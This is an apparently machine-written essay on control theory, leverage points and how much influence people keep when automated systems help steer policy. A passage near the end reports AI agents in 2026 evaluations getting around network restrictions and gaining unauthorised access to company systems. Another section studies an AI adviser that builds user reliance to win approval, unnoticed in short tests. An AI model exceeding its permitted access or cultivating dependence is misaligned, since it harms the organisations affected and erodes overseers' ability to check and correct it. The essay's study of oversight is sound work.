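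Simple feedback rules returned in 1993 with the Taylor rule. Chatelain and Ralf re-estimated it with revised data for the same years, 1987 to 1992. They found that the Federal Reserve had raised its rate by only 0.75 points for each one-point rise in inflation, rather than the 1.5 points in the rule, so the rule was more useful for advising the Federal Reserve than for describing what it had done.

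*The Limits of System Control Theory for Economic Policy-Making* gives two more reasons for the theory's modest influence. Engineers know their targets, but the public often doesn't know a government's targets or misunderstands them. Engineers also know which variables they control, but in economics it is often unclear which variable the government is using as its instrument. An outside analyst may therefore be unable to write down F or B with confidence, even with good data on the economy.

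### How central banks handle doubt about their models

For a long time, central banks paid little attention to errors in their models' coefficients. The economist William Barnett, who worked on the Federal Reserve's models in the 1970s, recalled that the simulations shown to its governors always used the single best estimate of each coefficient. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) describes later work by the Bank's staff on whether the kind of uncertainty Brainard studied could justify slower and smoother changes in interest rates.

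Feldstein's *Monetary Policy in an Uncertain Economy* distinguishes three approaches: formal optimisation and robust rules, informal rules such as Taylor's, and case-by-case judgement about the balance of risks. Central banks combine them. In 2012 Janet Yellen, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, presented an interest-rate path calculated by optimal control. The path minimised squared deviations of unemployment from 5.5% and inflation from 2%, together with squared changes in the interest rate. The calculation used one model, and policymakers could depart from its result.

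Scenarios have since become more prominent. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended in a review that the Bank of England publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast. In May 2025 the Bank presented one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation. The following month, European Central Bank staff published a mild and a severe scenario for trade tariffs.

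A scenario shows what could happen under different assumptions, but it does not determine a policy. If persistence is 0.7 in the main forecast and 1.1 in a scenario, the rules that exactly close the gap are -0.7y and -1.1y. The committee still has to decide whether to weight the two by probability, as Brainard would, or to minimize the largest miss by choosing -0.9y.

A tariff scenario calculated with the usual model changes the shock but keeps the coefficients, so it cannot show whether interest rates have lost some of their effect. Analysts can test for that only by changing the coefficients or running the same policy through a different model.

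## Comparing the formal tests with leverage points

A government that doubts its model usually still takes the structure of the economy as given and looks for the best settings for its policy instruments. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows thought that adjusting these settings gave a government the least influence. In *Leverage Points* (1999), she ranked twelve leverage points, which are places in a system where a small change can cause a large shift in the system's behaviour.

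### Meadows's twelve places

Meadows worked in system dynamics, a field founded by the engineer Jay Forrester. Its practitioners simulate businesses, cities and economies using models that consist largely of feedback loops, in which a change in one quantity eventually affects that same quantity. A balancing loop counteracts the change, as a thermostat does, and a reinforcing loop amplifies it, as compound interest does.

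Her list runs from the weakest place to the strongest. The last column translates it into the terms of a linear model.

| Rank | Place to intervene | In a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers such as taxes and subsidies | The input u, or the size of a coefficient |
| 11 | Sizes of buffers | How much of each variable persists (the diagonal of A) |
| 10 | Physical stocks and flows | Which entries of A are nonzero |
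| 9 | Lengths of delays | Extra state variables |
| 8 | Strength of balancing loops | Entries of A that together counteract a change |
| 7 | Strength of reinforcing loops | Entries of A that together amplify a change |
| 6 | Flows of information | C, and also A or B if somebody acts on the information |
| 5 | Rules | A, B and the limits on u |
| 4 | The system's power to reorganise itself | New variables and links in A and B |
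| 3 | Goals | F |
| 2 | The paradigm, or shared way of thinking | Which variables are in the state at all |
| 1 | The power to step outside any paradigm | No counterpart |

Meadows allowed exceptions to this order. A number can matter a great deal if it crosses a threshold that sets off one of the stronger mechanisms. For example, if automated investment's deviation from the baseline shrinks by 2% a year, about a third of it is left after 50 years. If the deviation grows by 2% a year, it is 2.7 times its original size by then. Meadows also warned that systems resist change most at the strongest leverage points. *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?* (Murphy, 2022) quotes her description of the list as "a work in progress".

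She took another warning from Forrester, who had noticed that people often know where a leverage point is but push it in the wrong direction. In his model of a city, building more subsidised housing for poor families left the city worse off. US policy at the time was to build a great deal of it. His conclusion was controversial, and it depends on his model being right.

### Changing the matrices

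In Kalman's tests, the matrices A, B, C and F are fixed, so a budget decision of any size leaves the rank of K unchanged. Meadows's strongest leverage points change those matrices.

One of her examples of an information flow is a 1986 US law that made factories publish their emissions of hazardous air pollutants. The law set no limits, but by 1990 emissions had fallen by 40%. In a model, publication adds a row to C. If firms then cut emissions because their neighbours complain, publication also adds a link to A. Without such a response, it lets people see more of the system without improving their ability to steer it.

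A new goal changes F. In the three-variable model, services collapsed when the legislature aimed for a fixed total of services and automated investment, even though that target met the rank condition, as services alone did. The test therefore does not show how much the outcome depends on the choice of goal.

A new paradigm can change what counts as a variable or an instrument, as happened when Phillips made government spending an input.

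### Two laws with the same rank

In the three-variable model, c is zero at first, so the public allocation to households does not affect automated investment and K has rank 2. The legislature could change this with a law that ties the two together. Suppose automated investment starts at 1 and grows by 5% a year (d = 1.05), and the legislature wants to hold services at 2.5 with decisions of at most 5. It is considering two laws:

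- A licensing law lets automated firms invest 0.1 more for every unit of the allocation (c = 0.1).
- A levy on automated firms rises with the allocation and lowers their investment by 0.1 for every unit (c = -0.1).

| Law | Rank of K | Result of holding services at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | Control fails in year 65 |
| Licensing law | 3 | Control fails in year 44 |
| Levy | 3 | Automated investment falls to its baseline in about 14 years |

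Both laws formally give the legislature full control, but under the licensing law it loses 21 years of control over services. Holding services at 2.5 takes an allocation of 1, and under the licensing law that allocation feeds the automated sector every year. The legislature could then restrain the sector only by giving households less, whereas under the levy it restrains the sector by giving them more. This is a small example of Forrester's warning, since both laws use the same link and differ only in its sign.

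The legislature can stop the growth without changing the allocation if it introduces the levy by year 14. After that, automated investment is above 2 and grows by more than the 0.1 that the levy removes, so the legislature would have to raise the allocation, at least for a while, to stop the growth.

Someone reading Meadows's list would be more likely to think of such a law than someone testing the existing matrices. But the list places both laws under "rules", so telling them apart requires the equations.

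The law could also become part of the model, with c as a second input v that the legislature sets:

```
x3(t+1) = v(t) x2(t) + d x3(t)
```

This equation is not linear, because v is multiplied by the allocation. At the baseline the allocation is zero, so v has no effect and the linear test still gives rank 2. If the legislature holds the allocation at 2, v has its own column in B, (0, 0, 2), in the linear approximation, and the rank is 3. A change in the rules is then another input, though a slow one that courts or an upper house may block. Those bodies have their own rules, which someone could also try to change. Murphy calls leverage "fractal" because there are leverage points for reaching other leverage points.

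### Controllability in system dynamics models

*Structural Control Analysis of System Dynamics Models* (Li, 2020) adapts Lin's test, which uses only the pattern of connections, to the kind of model Meadows used. The state variables in these models are stocks, which accumulate over time, such as the houses in a city. The models also contain auxiliary variables, such as rent as a share of income, which the program recalculates at each time step to work out how one stock affects another.

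Lin's diagrams look like system dynamics diagrams, but their arrows can mean different things. In Lin's diagrams, an arrow means that one variable affects how fast another changes. In a system dynamics diagram, it may mean that one variable directly determines another's current value. A modeller who confuses the two can get the wrong answer. Delays cause a similar problem because each contains a hidden stock. Li gives an example of a system that seems controllable until the modeller draws in the hidden stock.

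Li's main theorem lets the modeller take a shortcut by redrawing every auxiliary variable as a stock and applying Lin's test. If the redrawn diagram passes, the original model's stocks are structurally controllable, but a failure is inconclusive. The theorem relies on Lin's linear theory, although Li stresses that system dynamics models are highly nonlinear and that many of their relationships cannot vary freely.

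Before using the test, the modeller has to separate inputs from parameters. For Li, a quantity set from outside is an input if the effect of changing it does not depend on the state. In a model of a warehouse, the rate at which goods on order approach their desired level is:

```
(desired level - present level) / adjustment time
```

Raising the desired level by 1 always has the same effect on this rate, so the desired level is an input. The effect of shortening the adjustment time depends on the gap between the present and desired levels, so the adjustment time is a parameter.

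This distinction suits linear tests but can mislead in public policy. The effect of a tax rate depends on how much people earn, so Li's criterion classifies the rate as a parameter even if parliament sets it every year. Li also writes that parameters do not affect the levels at which stocks settle, which is true of the warehouse's adjustment times but not of all parameters. In the three-variable model, for example, raising the persisting share of services from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the level of services that a constant allocation can support.

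The warehouse model has two stocks, goods on order and goods in store, and two inputs, their desired levels. Either input could control both stocks if orders could be negative, but two rules in the model prevent this. Li then removes one of the rules by imagining that the firm can take back goods already on order. The desired level of goods on order now gives full control, but the desired level of goods in store still does not. This change of rules makes one instrument more powerful than the other, which a list of instruments would not show.

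### Should a social model be fully controllable?

Li argues that a credible model of a society generally should not be fully controllable, although engineers usually want machines to be. Critics of social simulations complain that modellers can produce any result by adjusting enough numbers. A model that can reach every state, including ones that never occur in real life, is of little use for understanding the society. Li therefore recommends limits that keep variables within realistic ranges, such as a rule that a stock of houses cannot fall below zero.

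The argument is sound for such limits, but it confuses the freedom to choose a model's inputs with the freedom to choose its coefficients. With c = 0.1 and all its coefficients fixed, the three-variable model is controllable, yet each series of budgets leads to exactly one outcome, which data could contradict. A model with no inputs can fit almost any history if the modeller may choose the coefficients afterwards. Low controllability is therefore weak evidence that a model is credible, and it may only mean that the modeller left out an instrument.

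### Finding leverage points in advance

Li mentions several methods that system dynamicists have developed to find which feedback loops dominate a model's behaviour. One of them, loop eigenvalue elasticity analysis, measures how much a mode's rate of growth or decay changes when a loop becomes slightly stronger.

In the three-variable model with the licensing law and d = 1.05, one mode stays the same size from year to year if the legislature does nothing. Strengthening the loop between the allocation and automated investment by 1% reduces the factor by which the mode is multiplied each year by about 0.06%. Raising d by 1% increases that factor by 1.2%, about twenty times as much. By this measure, d is the best place to intervene. On Meadows's list, d could rank twelfth, as a number, or seventh, as the strength of a reinforcing loop.

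The method needs a full set of equations, and it compares only the loops that already exist. Without a law, c is zero, and 1% of zero is zero, so the missing link gets no score. To find it, the analyst has to test a nonzero value of c. Setting c to 0.1 would lower the growing mode's yearly factor from 1.05 to 1.

Many researchers have no equations, only a causal loop diagram, in which arrows marked plus or minus show which factors affect which. *Quantifying a Systems Map* (McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues, 2016) analysed such a diagram of childhood obesity with measures from network research and suggested that its most central factors could be leverage points. *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams* (Crielaard, Quax and colleagues, 2023) found 29 papers that use this approach, 22 of them published since 2021.

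Two common measures are betweenness and closeness. A factor has high betweenness if it lies on many of the shortest chains between other factors, and high closeness if its own chains to the rest are short. Crielaard and colleagues tested both measures on five diagrams of the same system, in which social norms and body weight affect each other. The diagrams differed in ordinary modelling choices, such as whether to show an intermediate step. One version would have given exactly the same simulation results as the original.

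The rankings still changed from diagram to diagram for three of the four measures they calculated. The ranking by the fourth, closeness calculated along the direction of the arrows, mostly stayed the same, but they suspect this was a coincidence. In the original diagram, the group's norm had higher betweenness than a person's weight, which would favour a community campaign. With the intermediate steps added, weight had higher betweenness, which would favour helping individuals to change their diets.

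Crielaard and colleagues also note that these measures ignore the plus and minus signs. A factor may score highly because it affects two others, even if one effect is wanted and the other is harmful. The same problem arises in the three-variable model. With c = 0, the allocation lies on the only path from automated investment to services, so it has the highest betweenness. It would have the same score whether automated investment was fading or growing, and a reader could not tell from the score that the allocation has no effect on automated investment.

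Despite their criticism, *Participatory System Mapping of a Hospice Care System With Hospice Stakeholders* (2026) still used centrality measures, together with a qualitative analysis, to identify fundraising as a leverage point. There is also no standard, widely accepted way to find leverage points by judgement, according to *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation* (2025).

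### Is the ranking right?

Most later research condenses Meadows's twelve places into four levels (parameters, feedbacks, design and intent), which David Abson and colleagues proposed in 2017. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, used these levels to classify the interventions in 301 studies of food and energy systems. Parameters made up 41%, feedbacks 17%, design 37% and intent only 5%. Much of the design category consisted of proposals to produce or share more knowledge, which Dorninger and colleagues consider a natural bias among scientists.

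The review concludes that researchers should pay more attention to goals and rules. But it only counts which interventions researchers studied, without measuring whether they worked, so it cannot show that deeper interventions achieve more. *Transformative potential of digital systems for promoting human-wildlife coexistence* (2026) uses the four levels as its measure of transformation, so it assumes their ranking and cannot test it.

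The main argument for the ranking is that the levels are nested. According to *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* (2023), a system's goals shape its institutions, its institutions shape its feedbacks, and the feedbacks determine which numbers people can or should adjust. This is plausible, but it shows only that goals constrain budgets, not that a year spent campaigning for a new goal achieves more than a year spent campaigning for a larger budget.

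*Enhancing the transformative potential of sustainability innovations* (2025) offers some evidence against concentrating on the deepest leverage points. Projects that tried to change people's values but lacked concrete, easily implemented measures had limited transformative potential. Most of the promising projects worked at both shallow and deep levels.

Murphy objects that Meadows supported her ranking of leverage points with little more than good arguments, comments from colleagues and her own experience, and that later authors have extended the list without testing it. Meadows had in effect already answered this by calling the list an invitation to think more broadly about how systems change. That is a fair defence of using the list as a checklist, but it does not justify using the ranking to decide where to spend public money.

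Leverage points would be difficult to test properly because researchers would have to compare the results of equally large changes at different points in a system, and there is no common unit for a tax rise and a new way of thinking. Control engineers can at least compare inputs by the energy each needs to reach a given state.

Leverage also depends on who is acting. In Murphy's example, a policymaker can change a system's rules much more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may do better to look for a weaker leverage point within reach. The result of Kalman's test also depends on who is acting. The activist can't use the levy as an input, but might be able to use a petition, a vote or a published figure. Whether any of these could bring about the levy depends on how legislators respond to them.

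## Judging human influence when automated processes also steer

A petition changes a budget only if somebody responds to it. When a ministry uses software to sort petitions, assess claims or draft the budget, the petition's effect also depends on how the software responds. Governments have always delegated decisions to officials, so delegation does not by itself reduce the public's influence. Its effect on that influence depends on how it changes the matrices in the model.

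### How delegation changes the matrices

In the three-variable model, the legislature's decision affects the allocation through b. Suppose a formula run by software comes to set 70% of benefits, and the legislature votes only on the rest. A vote that used to change benefits by 1 now changes them by 0.3, so b falls from 1 to 0.3. If the formula sets all benefits, b is zero and the legislature can't steer anything in the model.

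Human inputs can also weaken through disuse. Chin and colleagues cite research in which endoscopists who used AI continuously became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. An organisation can sometimes restore a lost input. The payments company Klarna shrank its workforce after an AI assistant took over two-thirds of its customer service chats in 2024. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring again. A ministry would find it harder to rehire if nobody outside it had learned to do the work.

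In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that institutions lose the ability to contest automated decisions once they treat human judgement as a wasteful delay. In the paper's simulations, this loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions. The simulations use assumed equations rather than data on real institutions, so these periods are not forecasts.

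Delegation can also create state variables that no human input reaches. Let x4 be the strictness of software that assesses benefit claims. If the software learns each year from its own past refusals, it might become 5% stricter a year:

```
x2(t+1) = 0.6 x2(t) - 0.2 x3(t) - 0.1 x4(t) + u(t)
x4(t+1) = 1.05 x4(t)
```

With c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the legislature could control all three original variables. There are now four variables, but K still has rank 3. The system is not even stabilisable, because the mode the legislature cannot reach is growing. A legal right to order the software's retraining would add the column (0, 0, 0, 1) to B and raise the rank to 4.

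If the same software also reports how well the state serves households, it changes C. Let the published figure be x1 + e, where the error e may take any value each year. Only a second source, such as an independent survey of households, could then separate x1 from e, as with the biased employment survey. Chin and colleagues mention a related problem in opinion polling, where replacing interviews with AI simulations reportedly made the results less accurate.

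Software that responds to the state alters A. Suppose a program tries to keep the allocation at its baseline by removing 0.5 of any deviation each year, so that the share that persists falls from 0.6 to 0.1. With automated investment at its baseline and c = 0, a permanent decision of 1 then eventually raises services by 2.8 instead of 6.25. The rank of K does not change.

Delegation can also add inputs and measurements. AI that detects illegal logging in satellite images adds a row to C. If software let tax inspectors audit automated firms they previously lacked the staff to check, the legislature could gain the tax instrument missing from the base model, which would raise the rank of K from 2 to 3.

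But the public does not necessarily control new inputs. In the earlier example, the government paid a thousand households the same benefit, so it could not control their savings separately. Software that set each household's benefit individually would give the government a thousand inputs, and K could have rank 1,000. This would increase the government's control over households without giving them any more control over the government.

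### When two parties share a target

A party that steers towards its own goal has to be analysed differently from a fixed formula, because it adjusts to what others do. Economists study such cases with policy games, in which several parties steer the same economy. In an influential 1983 game, Robert Barro and David Gordon found that monetary policy could not raise output, because wage setters anticipated it and asked for higher wages.

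Acocella and Di Bartolomeo (2005), in *Non-neutrality of economic policy*, explain many such results by applying Tinbergen's rule to each party separately. A party that satisfies the rule controls its targets. Two results follow:

- If one party controls its targets, the others cannot affect any target they share with it.
- If two parties both control a target and want different values for it, the game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of choices that every party would keep given what the others chose.

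The first result holds because the controlling party always sets its instruments so that every target takes its preferred value. Its best response to anything another party does to a shared target is to cancel the effect. The second result holds because one quantity cannot have two values at the same time.

For example, let y be the yearly rise in a city's rents, in per cent:

```
y = uH + uA
```

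The city council sets uH through subsidies and building permits, and landlords' pricing software sets uA. The council wants rents to rise by 1%, while the software targets 2%. If the measures have no drawback for either side, the council starts with uH = 1 and the software responds with uA = 1. The council then lowers uH to 0, and the software raises uA to 2. After ten rounds uH is -8 and uA is 10, and neither side has a reason to stop. In practice, the side that first reached the limit of its instrument would lose.

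Acocella and colleagues describe a similar conflict between countries. One country's external surplus is another's deficit, so n countries can choose only n - 1 of their balances independently. If every country pursues its own target, there is no equilibrium until one of them gives up using its instrument, and if none does, the result may be economic warfare. Even parties that agree on a target can fail to coordinate, since many combinations of their instruments would achieve it.

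A party can control some of the things it cares about without controlling all of them. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo consider a government with four instruments and five targets. If two of the instruments affect only two of the targets, the government can achieve those two exactly and has to compromise only on the other three. Several parties can also have this power jointly. Suppose one pricing program sets rents in the north of the city, another sets them in the south, and both have the same target rent for each district. Each program has too few instruments by itself, but together they have two instruments for two targets. Acocella and colleagues call this an implicit coalition. It would leave the council without influence even if the programs' owners had never spoken to each other.

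These results assume a static linear model, quadratic losses, perfect information and no penalty for using the instruments. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo assume perfect information because a party with private information may still have an effect. If the pricing software predicts uH = 0 and sets uA = 2, an unexpected cut of 0.5 by the council brings the rise down to 1.5%. The council therefore keeps some influence as long as the software cannot observe or predict its decisions.

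Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett (2005), in *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets*, extend both results to games that last many periods. They also show that, in a widely used model of monetary policy, small changes in how people form expectations can make a policy effective or ineffective. Applying the theory to software therefore requires knowing how the software predicts what people will do.

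### The cost of countering

The no-cost assumption matters most here. Let the software's owners pay a cost of k·uA² for moving rents, perhaps because higher rents leave flats empty. The software observes uH and then minimises:

```
loss = (uH + uA - 2)² + k uA²
```

Its best response is uA = (2 - uH) / (1 + k), which gives:

```
y = (2 + k uH) / (1 + k)
```

Each unit of uH therefore changes the outcome by only k / (1 + k).

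| k | Effect of one unit of uH | uH needed for a 1% rise | Rank, response included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | -3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | -99 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Impossible | 0 |

If an analyst tests the council's instrument alone, holding uA constant, the rank is 1 in every row. Including the software's response corrects this result only in the last row, where countering carries no penalty. At k = 0.01, the rank is still 1 even though the council has almost no influence.

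For any k above zero, the council can reach its goal if its own measures are free and unlimited. But if k is 0.25 and the measures cost the council uH², a council that weighs this cost equally against the squared distance from its goal would lower uH only to about -0.12. Rents would then rise by 1.58%, compared with 1.6% if it did nothing. An observer might conclude that the council does not care about rents, when stronger measures would have too little effect to justify their cost.

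The effect also depends on the outcome's weight in the software's objective. If missing the target counts four times as much and k is still 0.25, the effect of one unit of uH falls from 0.2 to 0.06. Results from minor decisions could therefore overstate people's influence on the decisions that matter most to the software's owners.

But people can also steer through the software's target. If a law lets the council set that target at r, the outcome is:

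```
y = (r + k uH) / (1 + k)
```

Raising r by 1 raises y by 0.8 when k = 0.25, and by 1 when countering is free. Cheap, effective automation therefore reduces the council's influence if the landlords choose the target and increases it if the council does.

The software must pursue the target that people meant to set. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for scanning a parcel's barcode at the right address. A driver can scan the code, collect the bonus and keep the parcel. Similarly, if the council's target covers only advertised rents, landlords could meet it and add fees elsewhere.

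### Advice that builds reliance

An AI system that only gives advice sets no rents and pays no benefits, so it might seem to have no instrument at all. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, examines what happens when people's reliance on advice grows with use. Reliance, written ε, is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes with each message:

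```
ε(t+1) = (1 - δ) ε(t) + η (1 - ε(t))
```

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 54% of the time after ten rounds, and eventually about 67%. If the adviser then stops building reliance, the reliance takes about 14 rounds to halve.

A person who follows advice in a share ε of cases uses their own judgement in the remaining 1 - ε. If legislators relied on a budgeting assistant in this way, their independent influence on the budget would fall to 1 - ε of its original level, even though they could reject any single recommendation.

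Oberman measures a person's power by the best result they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, this guarantee never rises as reliance grows. Because the measure considers the worst case, even a well-meaning adviser can reduce a person's power. For example, a person who always follows good directions may arrive sooner but be unable to find the way without them.

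Oberman then considers an adviser that maximises the person's approval across rounds. Building reliance lowers approval at first and raises it later, so it increases overall approval only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. A developer who tests the adviser in short sessions could therefore miss the behaviour. Checking each message for bad advice may also miss it, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

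A fixed cap on reliance limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose. Clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed.

Oberman's theorems are about a deliberately simple model. It treats reliance as a single number, although people may trust an assistant on recipes and not on politics. It also assumes that people either follow the advice or ignore it, whereas a driver who sees a recommended detour might infer a traffic jam and choose a third route. The model holds goals and unaided skills constant. If skills decline with disuse, comparing people with their original selves no longer shows what they could do today without help. *Who's in Charge?* found users who treated an AI assistant as an authority figure, which is some evidence that the concern is realistic, but the paper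 does not measure η or δ.

### Goals, information and time

According to Chin and colleagues, to have control a group must be able to set and reset its goals, it must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and its parts must pursue compatible goals. It also needs enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs it, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety.

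Requisite variety explains how people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Fake evidence takes much less work to generate than to check, so it can overwhelm a court whose judges and powers have not changed. In the linear model, the disturbances have grown while B and the limits on u have stayed the same.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop its consequences in time to make a difference. Those people need information, authority, independence and time, and must answer for failing to act.

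One of their examples shows that information can be recorded without being useful. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own past evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An observability test can show that a record contains enough information, but not that anyone will read it in time.

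Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. Suppose an office receives 10 software changes a week and can check 8. After a year it has 104 unchecked changes, or 13 weeks of checking. If AI doubles the number of changes and the office still checks 8 a week, the backlog after a year is 624 changes, or 78 weeks of checking. The office must then either delay the changes or let people use them unchecked. However, a developer could check minor changes quickly and neglect the dangerous ones, and average times would not show this.

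### Can anyone steer a society?

Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can disturb a society but not control it. They regard social systems as autopoietic, meaning that they continually reproduce themselves by their own internal logic. They compare politics to a turbulent ecology, prone to sudden shifts, and recommend "attunement", or acting in ways that fit how the system already works.

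Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is not so different from control, since it involves observing a system, shaping its conditions and seeing how it responds. A delivery company similarly influences its drivers through bonuses and rules without steering their trucks. They think the disagreement is partly about framing. They argue that without a concept of imperfect control, nobody could distinguish a government that can usually achieve its aims from one that cannot.

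This reply works if the responses are reasonably predictable. A bonus that usually speeds up deliveries is an input with an uncertain coefficient. But if the same measure helps one year and does harm the next, for no reason anyone can identify, the matrix B has no useful estimate, and Watson and Brezovec's description fits better.

Mueller, in *Control*, objects that a society has no single steersman or objective. A company can have a fairly clear goal, but the people in a society have their own wills and conflicting aims. Mueller points to Cybersyn, an early-1970s project to manage Chile's economy from a central computing hub, which failed to gather even the data needed for monitoring. A companion project, Cyberfolk, would have put a dial in every home so that people could show how satisfied they were with government policy. Nobody had settled how turning the dial would change a law, so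 in control terms Cyberfolk would have added a measurement without giving citizens an input.

Mueller's objection rules out claiming that a society as a whole is controllable without saying who controls it. We can still ask what a parliament, a union or an electorate can change while others pursue their own aims, the question policy games were designed to address. Mueller also suggests that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, must have sensed that feedback from controlled people "should also be controlling". A government that observes its citizens perfectly but ignores their objections would satisfy Kalman's tests without giving citizens' feedback any control over it.

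### Estimating human influence

Formal roles are a poor guide to who has influence. In 2025 Albania appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister, but Chin and colleagues say that it took over decisions "at least on paper". At Starbucks in South Korea, people held the formal roles. In May 2026 the company advertised a cup called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that a generative AI tool had allegedly produced. A diagram of the four-stage approval process would have shown input from seven people, but none of them stopped the slogan. Some approved the campaign without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

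Chin and colleagues also describe a US general who consulted ChatGPT about leadership decisions, and software in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged benefit applicants for fraud. These cases show ways delegation can go wrong, but not how often it does or what share of public and corporate decisions AI now shapes. Even a reliable count would not show who has influence, because an official might reject most of a program's recommendations or accept them all unread.

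Comparing human decisions with outcomes can mislead researchers about how much influence officials have. If officials approve whatever the software recommends, every outcome will match a human decision even though the officials have changed nothing. To estimate their influence, researchers need human decisions that vary for reasons unrelated to the software. An agency could have officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation, then check whether the outcomes change and stay changed after the software responds.

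In the rent example with k = 0.25, the true effect of one unit of uH is 0.2. Suppose the council randomly sets uH to 1 or -1, and other influences on rents have a standard deviation of 1. After 100 trials, the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.1, just small enough to distinguish 0.2 from zero. An agency that handles thousands of claims could run 100 trials in days. A parliament that passes one budget a year would take a century, and few people would want it to set budgets at random. Influence is therefore easiest to measure in small, frequent decisions, and the results may not apply to large, rare ones.

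Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a simpler indicator, the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. They consider it more informative than the number of times somebody stopped a system. It measures actual effects, so it would have exposed an approval process like the one at Starbucks. But a low number could mean the original decisions were good, and an organisation could raise the number by inviting challenges to trivial decisions. Independent reviewers could reduce both problems by choosing at random which decisions to challenge.

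An estimate of k / (1 + k) would show a decline in human influence as it happened. The rank of K would be a much worse indicator because, as in the rent example, it changes only when no influence is left.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 to 1 but acknowledges that this score does not show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has moderate influence or that a few company owners have nearly all the human influence. The paper also distinguishes low influence from permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have no realistic way to regain influence.

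An organisation has to try taking decisions back from automated systems to learn whether people could regain their influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the authority to stop a system as only a claim until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. A benefits agency, for example, could switch off its assessment software for a week each year and record how many claims its staff can still decide correctly.
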